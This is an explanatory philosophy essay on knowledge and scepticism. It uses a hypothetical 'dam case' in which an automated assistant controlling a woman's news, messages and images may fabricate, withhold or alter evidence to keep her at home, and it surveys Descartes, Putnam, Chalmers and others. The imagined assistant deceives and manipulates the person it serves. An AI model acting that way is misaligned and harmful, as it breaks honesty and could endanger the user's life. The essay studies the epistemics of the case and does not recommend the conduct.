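# Knowledge and evidence when a system controls what a person perceives

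## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has long dealt with the possibility that some powerful being controls what a person perceives. In a modern version of the problem, the being is a machine. A woman who lives in a town below a dam gets all her news, messages and images from an automated assistant, which can invent, withhold or change any of them. She wants to know whether the dam is sound. She asks for the latest inspection report, and the assistant shows her one in which the engineers found no fault. She asks for a photograph and sees a dry grey wall. She writes to a cousin who lives nearer the reservoir, and a reassuring answer arrives under the cousin's name. She would receive all of this if the dam were sound and the assistant honest, but also if the wall were cracked and the assistant had some reason to keep her at home.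 Does she know that the dam is sound? If not, could she do anything to find out?

We will call this the dam case. A controlling system is an intelligent system that can shape some or all of the information a person receives. A channel is any route by which information reaches a person, such as a news feed, a friend's letter, the eyes or memory. An independent channel is one that the controlling system cannot alter, and much depends on whether the woman has one.

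### What a system can do and how far it reaches

A controlling system may have one or more of four powers. It can fabricate evidence, as when the assistant writes a fake engineer's inspection report. It can select evidence. If eight inspections found the dam sound and two found seepage, the assistant can pass on only the eight, so that every report she reads is genuine. It can suppress messages, so that the cousin's warning never arrives or her own question never leaves the house. She can't tell whether a warning was blocked or never sent. And it can alter records, so that when she goes back to last spring's inspection log, it agrees with what the assistant shows her today.

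A system with only some of these powers leaves her with more evidence. If the assistant can select reports but cannot fabricate them, a clean report still gives her a little information, because the assistant would have had none to show her if every inspection had found cracks. An assistant that can fabricate reports could show her a clean one whatever the inspections found.

The other thing to settle is how far the control extends.

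| Reach of the system | In the dam case | What she can still use |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | The assistant writes her news feed, but the post and the telephone run separately | The cousin's letter, a call to the engineers |
| All external channels | Every report, message and picture passes through the assistant | Her own eyes, if she walks to the dam |
| The senses | A device supplies what she sees and feels when she gets there | Her memory of earlier visits, and reasoning |
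| Memory | She remembers a sound wall that she never saw | Reasoning, and how things seem to her now |
| Reasoning | She draws a bad inference and finds it convincing | At most, that she exists and that things seem to her a certain way |

The answer to her question can change from one row to the next. While the assistant controls only the news feed, she has one doubtful source and several others, as people ordinarily do. Once it controls every external channel, she can still walk to the dam and see whether the wall is standing or has visible cracks. But finding out whether water is seeping through the core takes instruments and people who can read them, and she normally has to be told the results. Once it controls her senses, the walk gives her no better evidence than the photograph. In the last row, even the argument for doubt is suspect, because she has to rely on her reasoning to conclude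 that it may be corrupt.

### Knowledge, justification and evidence

To know that the dam is sound, the woman must believe it, the belief must be true, and she must not be right by luck. Philosophers disagree about what rules out luck. A belief is justified if it is reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. A person who reads a flawless forgery of a report may be justified in believing that a dam is sound when it is about to fail, but she does not have knowledge, because her belief is false.

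Evidence is anything that bears on whether a claim is true, such as a gauge reading, a photograph, or the look of the wall. Testimony is what a person learns from being told by others, and it makes up more of what people know than they tend to notice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Skepticism* (2009), the thirteenth-century theologian Henry of Ghent argued that people must be able to rely on testimony, since otherwise nobody could know about the distant past or places they had never visited. In the dam case, the inspection report and the cousin's letter are, or appear to be, testimony.

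The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The odds a person should give the claim afterwards are the odds she gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the woman starts out 80 per cent confident that the dam is sound, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that honest inspectors would issue a clean report 90 per cent of the time for a sound dam and 10 per cent of the time for an unsound one. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, so a clean report should raise her odds to 36 to 1 and her confidence to about 97 per cent. If the assistant would instead show her a clean report whatever the state of the dam, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and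 her confidence should stay at 80 per cent.

### From a deceiving God to the brain in a vat

Medieval Christian philosophers came to this problem through theology. In 1277 Étienne Tempier, the bishop of Paris, condemned 219 propositions as heretical, including some that put limits on God's power. *The Genealogy of Demonology* (Leitz 2022) explains that after this, a philosopher could get into serious trouble for denying that God can directly produce any effect that a created thing produces. William of Ockham, a Franciscan, also held that God has this power. Since a tree causes a person's perception of it, God could produce that perception directly, and so could destroy the tree and keep the perception going.

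Ockham was not a sceptic. He was describing what God could do, not what God actually wills, and he had an elaborate theory on which a genuine perception of this sort could never ground the false judgement that the tree is there. His student Adam Wodeham rejected the theory. Wodeham could find no mark that distinguishes the true perception from the false one, and he concluded that a judgement such as "this is white" is certain only if God is not deceiving the person who makes it, though he still thought perception generally reliable. William Crathorn, who worked at Oxford around 1330, used the example of a torch whirled in the dark so that it seems to draw a circle of fire. He thought God could preserve that circle in a person's head for a year. Crathorn regained his trust in the senses by appealing to God's goodness, which he took to rule out deception on that scale.

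The medieval writers also differed over how far deception or doubt could extend. On Leitz's account, Thomas Aquinas thought that demons (literal fallen angels) deceive people by manipulating vapours in the body, so they could cause hallucinations but could not mislead anyone about mathematics or about whether an external world exists. At the other extreme, Nicholas of Autrecourt, in Paris, told a colleague that the colleague's views should be rejected because they would leave him uncertain of the past, of whether he was seeing or hearing, and even of his own mind.

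The best-known version of the problem appears in Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, here in Ian Johnston's 2012 translation). Descartes wanted foundations for the sciences that nobody could doubt, so he resolved to withhold assent from anything uncertain and to look for a reason to doubt the source of his beliefs. Almost everything he believed had come through the senses, which had sometimes misled him about small or distant things. Those errors did not seem reason enough to doubt that he was sitting by the fire with a paper in his hands. But he had believed the same thing in dreams while lying undressed in bed, and he could find no certain sign that distinguishes waking from sleep.

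Descartes's dream argument did not cast doubt on arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. He then considered that an all-powerful God might have arranged for there to be no earth or sky while both appear to him exactly as they do, and might make him go wrong each time he adds two and three. To the objection that God is too good for that, he answered that such goodness should also rule out occasional deception, and it plainly does not. Some would rather deny that God exists, but he answered that the less powerful the cause of his own existence, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he always errs. Finally, he imagined a demon, "at once omnipotent and supremely cunning", that devotes all its energy to deceiving him.

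Descartes found one belief that the demon could not make false, which was that he exists. If the demon deceives him, then he exists to be deceived, so "I am, I exist" is true whenever he thinks it. He added that even if he is asleep and there is no light or heat, he certainly seems to see light and feel heat, and this seeming cannot be false. The woman below the dam likewise cannot be wrong that she seems to be looking at a dry wall, but nothing about the wall itself follows from this.

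To recover the rest, Descartes argued that his idea of a supremely perfect being could have come only from such a being, so God exists, and that a perfect God would not deceive. He concluded that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. He also concluded that bodies exist, because God gave him a strong inclination to believe in them and no means of discovering that the belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997) records that six sets of objections and replies appeared with the first edition. In one of them, Antoine Arnauld charged Descartes with arguing in a circle. Descartes needs God to guarantee that clear and distinct ideas are true, a role Lydia Jaeger also finds for God in his system, yet he relies on such ideas to prove that God exists. His defenders have offered several solutions, but none has won general agreement. The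 woman would face the same problem if she tried to establish the assistant's honesty from records that the assistant supplied.

The Persian theologian al-Ghazali met a similar obstacle more than five centuries earlier. He came to doubt his senses and then reason, and he saw that any proof that might cure him would have to start from the principles he was doubting. He wrote that he stayed in that state for almost two months, until God restored his trust by casting a light into his breast rather than by a proof.

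Philosophers today more often discuss a brain in a vat. In Leitz's version, researchers a century from now wire the brains of volunteers to electrodes, and an AI stimulates them to produce the experiences and false memories of an ordinary life. A small part of this is already possible. Leitz cites an experiment in which researchers stimulated one region of a patient's brain and he saw a train station in his own neighbourhood. The full scenario is a sceptical hypothesis, which is a possibility in which experience is as it is now but most beliefs about the world are false. Leitz points out that ordinary dreams do not qualify, because a dreamer can test them. Clocks in dreams give no stable reading, and a hand may pass through a solid object. No such test can detect the vat, because whatever a person observes is just as probable if she is a brain in a vat as if she is not. The likelihood ratio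 is therefore 1 for every observation she could make. Sceptics conclude that she does not even know that she has hands. Hilary Putnam, who made the example famous in 1981, argued that the hypothesis refutes itself.

### A possible deceiver and a known one

Descartes had no evidence that a demon existed. He introduced it as a counterweight to his old opinions, which kept coming back out of habit. He granted that those opinions were "still very probable" and more reasonable to believe than to deny. He thought extreme distrust was harmless because, for the moment, he was concerned with knowledge and had no decision to make. Someone can accept that the demon is possible and still believe they are sitting by a fire in a dressing gown, reasoning that a possibility with no evidence for it is a poor reason to change one's mind.

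That reply is much harder to accept in the dam case, because the woman knows that everything she reads comes through the assistant and that the assistant can change it. Philosophers call such information a defeater, meaning that it removes the support a belief had, for instance by showing that its source may be unreliable. An engineer who trusts a pressure gauge is in a similar position if he learns that a stranger has had a key to the gauge room for a month. He has not learned that the reading is wrong, but he can no longer rely on it as he did, and it would be odd to tell him that tampering is a mere possibility. The woman must also use her answer to decide whether to go on sleeping below the dam.

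Leitz finds a step in this direction within the medieval debate. Ockham discussed deception by God only as an abstract possibility, whereas Crathorn offered what he took to be a real case. A Christian and a pagan look at a consecrated host and have the same sensations, but the pagan believes it is bread, although according to Catholic doctrine it no longer is. Crathorn does not seem to have noticed how awkward this was for his claim that God would never mislead people.

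Knowing that a system can deceive is not the same as knowing that it does. An honest assistant with the same access would also show her a clean report if the dam were sound. The probability that this assistant is lying depends on facts about it, such as who built it and what anyone would gain if she stayed. Such facts exist about a machine, though she may have trouble finding them, and nobody has any about the demon. The demon also has whatever abilities Descartes gave it, while a real system has only those its makers managed to build, which may fall far short of controlling her senses. Her doubt is therefore better founded than his but narrower. It gives her a strong reason to question the inspection report but, by itself, almost no reason to question whether she has hands.

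## The case that a controlled person knows nothing about the world

Philosophical scepticism is the view that people lack knowledge they ordinarily take themselves to have. Denying that anyone knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even does not count as scepticism, because nobody claims to know this. A sceptic about the external world holds that people do not know that it is sunny outside or that they have hands. In the dam case, the sceptic first challenges the woman's belief that the dam is sound, then everything else she has learned through channels the assistant can alter. PhilPapers' *Perception and Skepticism*, a guide to the literature, organises the debate around two sceptical arguments, one from closure and one from underdetermination.

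### The argument from closure

Let the deception hypothesis be that the dam is unsound and the assistant is making it look sound. The argument then runs:

1. If the woman knows that the dam is sound, she can know that the deception hypothesis is false.
2. She cannot know that the deception hypothesis is false.
3. Therefore she does not know that the dam is sound.

The opening premise rests on the closure principle. Roughly, if someone knows one thing and knows that another follows from it, she is in a position to know the other thing too. The inference about the dam is simple, because a sound dam cannot be an unsound dam in disguise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* illustrates that only some properties carry over from a claim to its consequences. Truth always does, but surprise may not. It might be surprising that Tomás is taller than his father, but it is not surprising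 that he is taller than someone. Knowledge and justification do not carry over without limit either, because every claim entails every truth of logic, including those too complicated for anyone to understand. Defenders of closure therefore restrict it to consequences that the person can grasp, that obviously follow, and that could have been false, and the argument about the dam meets all three conditions.

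The sceptic supports the other premise by pointing out that the woman below the dam would have the same clean report, the same photograph and the same letter from her cousin if the deception hypothesis were true. The sceptic cannot also require that she would have stopped believing the dam was sound if it were unsound, because that is too strict a condition for knowledge in general. Someone who leaves a glass of iced lemonade in the hot sun for half an hour can know without checking that it is no longer cold, even though she would still believe this if by some freak it had stayed cold. She has good evidence because she knows about the sun, the half hour and what happens to ice. The sceptic's complaint is that the woman below the dam has no comparable evidence against the deception hypothesis.

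### The argument from underdetermination

The underdetermination argument reaches the same conclusion without using closure:

1. The woman knows that the dam is sound only if her evidence favours this over the deception hypothesis.
2. Her evidence does not favour it.
3. Therefore she does not know that the dam is sound.

On the figures used earlier, the clean report slightly favours the deception hypothesis. Honest inspectors clear a sound dam 90 per cent of the time, whereas an assistant trying to hide an unsound one would show her a clean report every time. Suppose that before asking she thought it eight times as likely that the dam was sound and the assistant honest as that the deception hypothesis was true. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so after reading the report she should think it only 7.2 times as likely. She is still fairly confident that the dam is sound, but the report did not produce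 that confidence. The sceptic will ask where the original odds of eight to one came from, and whether the assistant influenced them.

The coherence of the woman's evidence in the dam case counts against deception only to the extent that the assistant is bad at deceiving her. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a similar point about coherence against the idea that he is living in a computer simulation, since most programs that generated such a simulation would produce experiences far more fragmented and chaotic than his. To the objection that whoever runs the simulation would want it to be coherent, he replies that nobody is entitled to assume in advance that anyone is running it or what they want. That reply doesn't apply to the dam case, which includes an assistant trying to keep the woman at home, and such an assistant has an obvious use for a letter that agrees with the photograph.

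Another answer disputes that her evidence is the same either way. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of what she knows. If an honest assistant has told her what the engineers found, she may know what they found, which would give her evidence that a deceived person lacks. Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, argues that the underdetermination argument begs the question against anyone who is not already a sceptic, and that the closure argument rests on assumptions a non-sceptic need not accept. The sceptic can fairly reply that the woman cannot tell which body of evidence she has. Externalists, who hold that knowledge can depend on facts the believer cannot detect, deny that she needs to be able to tell.

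### The standard replies when the deceiver is real

Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, describes sceptical arguments as paradoxes: valid arguments from plausible premises to an absurd conclusion. Most philosophers assume that some premise is false but disagree about which. They designed their replies for deceiving demons and brains in vats, but it makes a difference when the deceiver is a machine in the woman's house.

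In *Proof of an External World* (1939), G. E. Moore replied to the sceptic by holding up one hand and then the other and concluding that external objects exist. Moore accepted the sceptic's premise that he could know he had hands only if he knew he was not a bodiless mind having hallucinations. Since he knew he had hands, he concluded that he also knew he was not such a mind. He also thought it more reasonable to believe that he had hands than to believe any philosophical premise implying that he did not know this. Crispin Wright objects that seeing a hand supports the belief in a hand only for someone who already has reason to believe in a material world. He compares Moore to a man who sees a girl, judges from her looks that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jessica's identical twin. James Pryor defends Moore by arguing that experience justifies belief directly, without any prior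 argument against hallucination, though he allows that this justification is fallible.

As long as the assistant has no access to her senses, the woman can say everything Moore said about her hands. She could argue in the same way that the report is clean, so the dam is sound, so the assistant is not hiding an unsound one, but this argument is much worse. It is the argument about the twins, made by someone who knows that there is a twin. She also isn't surer that the dam is sound than she is of the sceptic's premise, because that premise now rests on a fact about what the assistant can do. Pryor's view doesn't help much either, since her knowledge of that fact is a defeater.

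Fred Dretske rejected the closure principle itself. In his 1970 example, a father at the zoo sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells his son that they are zebras. Most people would say he knows this. But the animals' appearance and the sign are no evidence that they are not mules the zoo has cleverly disguised, since disguised mules would look the same and stand behind the same sign. Dretske concluded that the father can know they are zebras without knowing that they are not disguised mules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that closure does not require the same evidence for both beliefs. The father may need a separate reason for dismissing the possibility of mules, and if he had good grounds to suspect a disguise, he would have to rule it out before he was justified in believing they are zebras.

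Dretske's verdict is plausible because zoos do not normally paint mules. If the father had walked past a workshop full of mules and black and white paint, he would not tell his son so confidently that the animals were zebras. The woman has similar evidence that what she sees may be faked. That evidence undermines her belief about the dam itself, so giving up closure would not restore it.

Robert Nozick's account of knowledge also conflicts with closure. He held that a person knows something only if she would not believe it, using the same method, if it were false. The woman can know that she has hands, because she would see if one were missing, but she can't know that she isn't a brain in a vat, because she would still believe she wasn't if she were one. Her belief that the dam is sound passes Nozick's test if the assistant would have told her about a crack, but fails if it would have hidden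 the crack, even if the dam is sound.

A different group of replies keeps the ordinary idea of knowledge but limits what a person has to rule out. Goldman (1976) proposed that knowing something means being able to tell its truth apart from relevant alternatives. Stine (1976) agreed that ruling out the alternatives relevant to a context is enough. A note in Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970, reprinted 2016) suggests that an alternative is relevant if it might have come about in the existing circumstances had things gone differently. Descartes's demon fails this test, so people can ignore it. But an assistant that controls all of the woman's news, and whose makers may profit from keeping her where she is, might well have hidden a crack. She cannot ignore that possibility, although she can still ignore the possibility that her kitchen table is an illusion. She could ignore both if the assistant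 really were incapable of lying, whether or not she knew it.

Contextualists claim that the standards for words such as "know" and "justified" shift from one conversation to another, as they do for "tall" between a class of ten-year-olds and a professional basketball team. In a philosophy seminar, almost nobody counts as justified in believing that they have hands, but in everyday conversation nearly everyone does. On this view, the sceptic's conclusion is true in the seminar and harmless elsewhere. In the woman's town, though, the doubt isn't confined to seminars, because a neighbour deciding whether to evacuate would also bring up tampered reports. A related view makes knowledge depend on what is at stake for the believer. A faint memory of orange juice in the fridge may be enough for someone who is thirsty but too little for a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. The woman's stakes are high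 too, because she sleeps below the dam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more basic objection that contextualism only addresses how much justification a person needs. The sceptic claims that the woman has none against the deception hypothesis, so contextualists need an independent argument that she has some.

The same objection applies to the reply that knowledge does not require certainty. That reply succeeds against a sceptic who relies only on the possibility of error, since a passenger can know that his train leaves at nine even though timetables sometimes contain misprints. But the closure argument works at any standard. If the woman's belief about the dam is justified to some degree, whatever obviously follows from it is justified to at least that degree, and the sceptic denies that she has any justification for rejecting the deception hypothesis. To answer this, she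 needs grounds that did not come from the assistant. If she learned at school that dams of this type rarely fail, for example, she may have a reasonable belief, and by a moderate standard even knowledge, but the clean report adds nothing to it.

### Whether the doubt undermines itself

Many of these replies weaken because the woman knows that the controlling system exists. But if the system controls all her evidence, it also controls her evidence that it exists, so it is unclear how she knows this. The sceptic cannot easily hold both that the deceiver is real, so that the woman cannot dismiss it, and that its control is complete, so that she knows nothing else.

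Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, finds the same difficulty in an argument by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom estimates that advanced civilisations would have enough computing power to run enormous numbers of simulations of their ancestors. Unless almost no civilisations get that far, or almost none that do are interested in running such simulations, nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, and each of us should take seriously the idea that we are. Birch replies that Bostrom needs good scientific evidence about the physical limits of computers, but also assumes that people have no evidence that they are flesh and blood. Birch calls this combination selective scepticism, and objects that a person's access to facts about her own body seems at least as good as her access to facts about the limits of computation.

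Birch thinks a simulated person could not even infer that the computers outside the simulation are as powerful as the ones she sees. The simulators would not have to build powerful virtual machines, because they could just make it look to one observer as if such machines existed. She could infer only that at least one such simulation is possible. By the same reasoning, if everything the woman reads is fabricated, she learns very little about real machines from an article about machines that can fabricate everything.

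Statistics about deception have a similar problem. Birch imagines being told that 60 per cent of people carry a certain stretch of DNA, but only non-carriers reliably receive the true figure. If he is a carrier, the real proportion could be anything, so he has no clear reason to put his own chance of being a carrier at 60 per cent or more. A woman who reads on her assistant's screen that 60 per cent of assistants deceive their owners is in the same position, because she can rely on the figure only if her own assistant is honest.

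In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2017) discusses a stranger case from cosmology, the Boltzmann brain. This is a conscious arrangement of matter that forms by chance, with false memories. According to some theories, the universe will last so long that these brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, which suggests that anyone who accepts such a theory is probably one of them. Repeating an observation does not rule this out. Carroll imagines a scientist who looks again for the radiation left over from the Big Bang and still finds it, but in a universe of random fluctuations, most observers who seem to remember doing this are fluctuations too.

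But someone whose memories formed at random has no reason to trust the physics she remembers, and that physics is what led her to think she was a Boltzmann brain. Carroll calls a theory like this cognitively unstable, because nobody can accept it and also believe they have good reason to. He admits that such a theory could be true and that no evidence could make it noticeably less likely. He advises giving it a probability of zero, or very close to it, before looking at any evidence, if only on pragmatic grounds.

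The woman would have the same problem if she concluded from the news that all the news is fake. Carroll's advice would let her set that conclusion aside, but it would give her no evidence about the dam. The advice also does not apply to the narrower suspicion that the assistant falsifies reports about the dam, because she can believe that and still have good reasons for believing it.

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. He describes someone who swallows a pill from a bottle that he takes to contain aspirin and then reads the label. It identifies the drug as Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If he trusts the label, he should think he has taken a drug that makes labels untrustworthy. If he distrusts it, he seems to have no reason to think he has taken the drug. Elga's solution is to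 ask how likely he was to have this experience under each hypothesis, given what he believed beforehand:

- If he was certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could make him misread it, then seeing the name proves that he took it. He would have seen "aspirin" otherwise.
- If he also gave a small probability to many other explanations, such as a different drug, failing eyesight or a labelling mistake, he should conclude that something is wrong without being confident about what.
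- If Labelscramble produces random strings of a hundred characters, while a careless labeller would use the name of a real drug, then reading a real drug's name is strong evidence that he did not take Labelscramble.

A faculty can therefore give a person evidence that it is failing, and he can use that evidence without trusting the faculty. Suppose a message on the woman's screen says that the assistant fabricates everything she sees. A properly working assistant would presumably almost never display such a message, so something is probably wrong, whether a fault, a prank, an intruder or a dishonest assistant. The message is weaker evidence of complete control, because a system with complete control and something to hide would have little reason to announce it.

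On Elga's model, the woman's doubt need not refute itself, but the model relies on what she had reason to believe before the message arrived. The man with the pill already knows something about drugs, labels and his own eyesight before he looks at the bottle, and the woman needs similar knowledge about assistants.

### What she learned before the system gained control

She may have acquired it while she still had an independent source of information. Suppose that six years ago, before the assistant had access to anything, she read the contract, met the engineers and watched them demonstrate how the assistant could rewrite a message. Birch allows that selective scepticism would be reasonable for someone whose evidence about a particular matter was equally accurate whichever situation she was in. He sees no reason to expect simulators to provide such evidence, since they might mislead their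 creations about the laws of physics. But the woman read the contract before the assistant could alter it, so she has reason to expect it to be an equally good guide whether the assistant is now lying or honest.

This rescues the claim that the system exists, but also much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* considers a person whose brain has only recently been put in a vat. She is wrong about what is in front of her, but the sceptical argument leaves intact much of what she already knew, such as where she was born. Similarly, if the woman can rely on her memory of the contract, she can rely on her memory of the town, her cousin, and a tour of the dam that same year. She can no longer observe the world as it is now, and some of her older knowledge will go out of date sooner than the rest. After six years the valley will still be in the same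 place, but a wall could have cracked.

She also has to be right about when the control began. If the company that built the assistant was already handling her post before she signed, the contract could be a forgery. And if the system can alter her memory, she might seem to remember the contract whether or not she ever read it. Her evidence for the system would then be as doubtful as the rest of her evidence. Complete control would again be only a possibility, like Descartes's demon, and the replies from Moore and the defenders of relevant alternatives would be as strong against it as they are against the demon.

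But the sceptic does not have to believe in the system. The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics, who suspended judgement on everything, argued from premises that their opponents accepted, without endorsing them. A sceptic could likewise tell the woman that she believes a system controls all her evidence, and that by her own standards she should therefore trust none of it. This would show that her beliefs conflict, but not which of them to give up, and she might reasonably give up the belief that the control is complete.

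### What the sceptic concedes

The usual sceptic about the external world accepts that the woman knows she exists and knows her present experience, the two things the demon could not deceive Descartes about. The sceptic doesn't extend this to past experience, because knowing how the wall looked a minute ago takes memory. Some philosophers think people can be wrong even about their present experience, as when someone mistakes acute discomfort for pain. The Pyrrhonians did not grant knowledge of how things seem.

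It is harder to say whether the woman knows simple mathematics. She did not learn from a news feed that two and three make five, and forging or withholding reports cannot make it false. To mislead her about it, a system would have to control her reasoning as well as her evidence, a power that Descartes gave his deceiving God and Aquinas denied to demons. A system could more easily mislead her about longer calculations, because she has to remember the earlier steps, write them down or use a calculator, and the system may control any of these. A sceptic could therefore accept that she knows small sums but deny that she knows the total of a long column of figures. She can work out that water rising two centimetres a day will rise sixty centimetres in thirty days, but she got the two-centimetre figure from a gauge reading on the assistant's screen, which could be false.

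## The claim that wholesale deception is impossible

The sceptical arguments assume that a person in a fully controlled world would have mostly false beliefs. Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers both deny this, at least for someone who has lived in such a world since birth. Suppose for now that the woman has been a brain in a vat all her life, and that a computer has always supplied her experience of the town, her cousin and the dam.

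### Putnam's argument about reference

Putnam asks what makes a thought or a word be about one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a Martian who has never had any contact with trees, even through a visitor from Earth. The Martian sees a blob of paint that happens to look exactly like a tree and forms a mental image of it. Putnam thinks the image does not represent a tree, because nothing connects it to trees. He makes a similar point about words with Twin Earth, a planet that seems just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. When people there say "water", they are talking about XYZ. Semantic externalism is the view that meaning depends on a speaker's surroundings in this way. It is a separate claim from externalism about knowledge.

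The contact can be indirect. People can talk about mammoths without having met one, because others have passed the word down to them. Putnam therefore chose a vat world in which nobody could pass on a word. It contains only brains, a vat and the computers that stimulate them, it came about by pure chance, and it has always been that way. Kraft (2020), in *Brains in a Vat and Memory*, sets out the argument roughly as follows, and each person has to run it for herself:

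1. In my language, "hand" refers to hands.
2. A lifelong brain in a vat has never had causal contact with hands.
3. Without such contact, direct or indirect, a word cannot refer to hands.
4. So in the language of a lifelong brain in a vat, "hand" does not refer to hands.
5. Therefore I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

In *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, Thorpe (2018) uses a version of the argument about the hypothesis that I am a brain in a vat. If I had always been a brain in a vat, I would never have had the right kind of contact with brains, so I could not think that I was one. But I can think it, so I have not always been one.

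A brain in a vat still has beliefs, and most of them may be true. On the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as most plausible, the brain's word "tree" refers to the part of the program that regularly gives it treelike experiences, so the brain is right if it thinks "here is a tree" while that part is running. Likewise, if some stable state of Descartes's demon produces every treelike experience, the victim's word "tree" refers to that state, and she has as many true beliefs about things outside her mind as anyone else. If the demon produced experiences at random, her words would refer to nothing and her sentences would be meaningless, including any she used to state the sceptical argument.

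Critics object that I cannot know that my word "hand" refers to hands unless I already know I am outside the vat. Putnam's defenders reply that any speaker can say that her word "hand" refers to hands, whatever language she turns out to speak, as long as the word refers to something. A brain in a vat could go through the same five sentences, but it would be proving something about parts of a program. A harder problem is that if the content of my thoughts depends on surroundings I cannot inspect, it is unclear how I can tell by introspection which thoughts I am having.

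Kraft says the argument has persuaded few philosophers, and Thorpe says very few have claimed it is unsound. Both can be right, because philosophers most often respond by accepting the argument but objecting that it applies only to brains that have been in vats their whole lives.

### Chalmers on simulated objects

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), an essay about the film in which machines keep people in a simulated world, Chalmers argued that a brain in a vat has largely correct beliefs about its world if it has spent its whole life there. He developed the idea in *Reality+* (2022). He holds that the objects in a lifelong simulation are real digital objects, so someone who found out she lived in one would learn what tables are made of, but she would be wrong to conclude that there are no tables.

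Chalmers restates the main premises in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). If people are in a simulation, then some being created their world, and the physics of that world runs on bits of information. Physical theories describe structure, meaning how things are arranged and how they affect one another. A photon is therefore whatever plays the role that physics gives to photons. If a pattern of bits in the computer plays that role, the pattern is a photon, and by the same reasoning a larger pattern can be a dam. When a lifelong inhabitant of the simulation thinks the dam is sound, she is thinking about a digital dam that holds back digital water, and she is right if it will hold.

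Terry Horgan objects that experience acquaints people directly with properties such as shape and distance, and that nothing inside a computer has these properties in the way it seems to. Chalmers grants that a simulated world would not be the way experience presents it, but he thinks the ordinary world isn't either. Physics has found no primitive redness on the surface of apples, and space is not the fixed Euclidean container it appears to be. Yet it is still true that apples are red and that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. This is a good reply if ordinary beliefs about objects require only structure, but Horgan could still insist that beliefs about space require more.

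Chalmers does not extend the argument to conscious minds. He holds that no description of what a system does settles whether it is conscious, so the woman's cousin could write convincing letters without having any experiences. Grace Helton argues that simulators might prefer to build worlds with only one conscious inhabitant, because such worlds would take fewer resources to run or involve less suffering. Chalmers replies that even if simulators built a million such worlds for every world with a billion conscious people, the crowded worlds would still contain a thousand times as many conscious people. This gives the woman some reason to think that other people in her world are conscious, though it depends on guesses about what simulators would build.

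The two philosophers also disagree about what she can know. Putnam concludes that she has not always been in a vat. Chalmers thinks nobody can know that they are not in a simulation, partly because he takes seriously Bostrom's argument that simulated people may greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. He compares this to learning from a reliable authority that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. Someone who then seems to see a cat should be only 50 per cent confident that it is there, even if they did not take the drug. Chalmers finds being in a simulation less alarming than being drugged, because most of a simulated person's beliefs would still be true.

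### Capture in mid-life

Suppose that the woman in the dam case lived an ordinary life until the system took over her senses last year. She learned the word "dam" from real dams, so when she thinks that the dam is sound, she is thinking about the concrete one above her town. That dam may have collapsed in March while the simulated one still looked dry. Putnam's argument can't show that she isn't in this position, because she has had enough contact with dams and brains to think about it. Chalmers's argument doesn't make her belief true either, because her belief is about the concrete dam and not the digital one.

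If she stayed in the simulation long enough, her words might come to refer to the things in it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a mistake. Philosophers generally agree that such shifts take time. A shift would make more of her new beliefs true, but it would give her no information about the concrete dam.

Thorpe lists eight philosophers who concluded from cases of recent capture that Putnam's argument is useless against the closure argument. He disagrees, because a sceptic who relies on recent capture has to leave the victim's older beliefs intact, and the victim can use those beliefs as evidence. Thorpe imagines that his laptop has just vanished and that evening light reflected off a glass table has produced a perfect illusion of it. He would have the same visual experience either way, but he has good reason to think such reflections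 are vastly improbable. Similarly, he can use as evidence against recent capture his belief that a year ago nobody was close to being able to put a brain in a vat, or had any motive for doing it to him.

The sceptic could say that Thorpe was captured earlier. But by the time Thorpe had learned what a brain is, he already had many beliefs about the world that count against capture. If he was captured too early to have formed those beliefs, he would never have learned what a brain is, and Putnam's argument would apply again. The sceptic could instead say that Thorpe was in a vat until last year and then received a body, but Thorpe can reply that nobody has come across any old vat machinery. If the sceptic combines the two stories, so that Thorpe had a body only for an instant between one vat and the next, Thorpe would again have had no time to learn what a brain is. Thorpe concludes that every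 sceptical hypothesis is defeated either by Putnam's argument or by ordinary evidence.

Thorpe's conclusion depends on Putnam's argument being sound, and on the sceptic letting people keep their ordinary beliefs until someone gives them a reason to doubt them. It also depends on what the victim remembers. Thorpe can dismiss the possibility that he was recently captured because he remembers a world in which capture was impossible. The woman remembers signing a contract for an assistant that could rewrite her messages. If she also remembers the company announcing a device that supplies sights and sounds, capture is more likely given her older beliefs.

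Kraft agrees with Thorpe that recent capture alone makes a weak sceptical hypothesis. Besides the fact that the technology doesn't exist, he mentions that the scheme would be expensive, that nobody has a reason to choose him, and that kidnappers would have to pick his lock, silence his dog and get past the neighbours. But all of this evidence comes from memory, and Kraft sees no reason why a sceptic should be allowed to attack perception but not memory. Putnam had suggested in passing that an evil scientist might erase the victim's memory of the operation.

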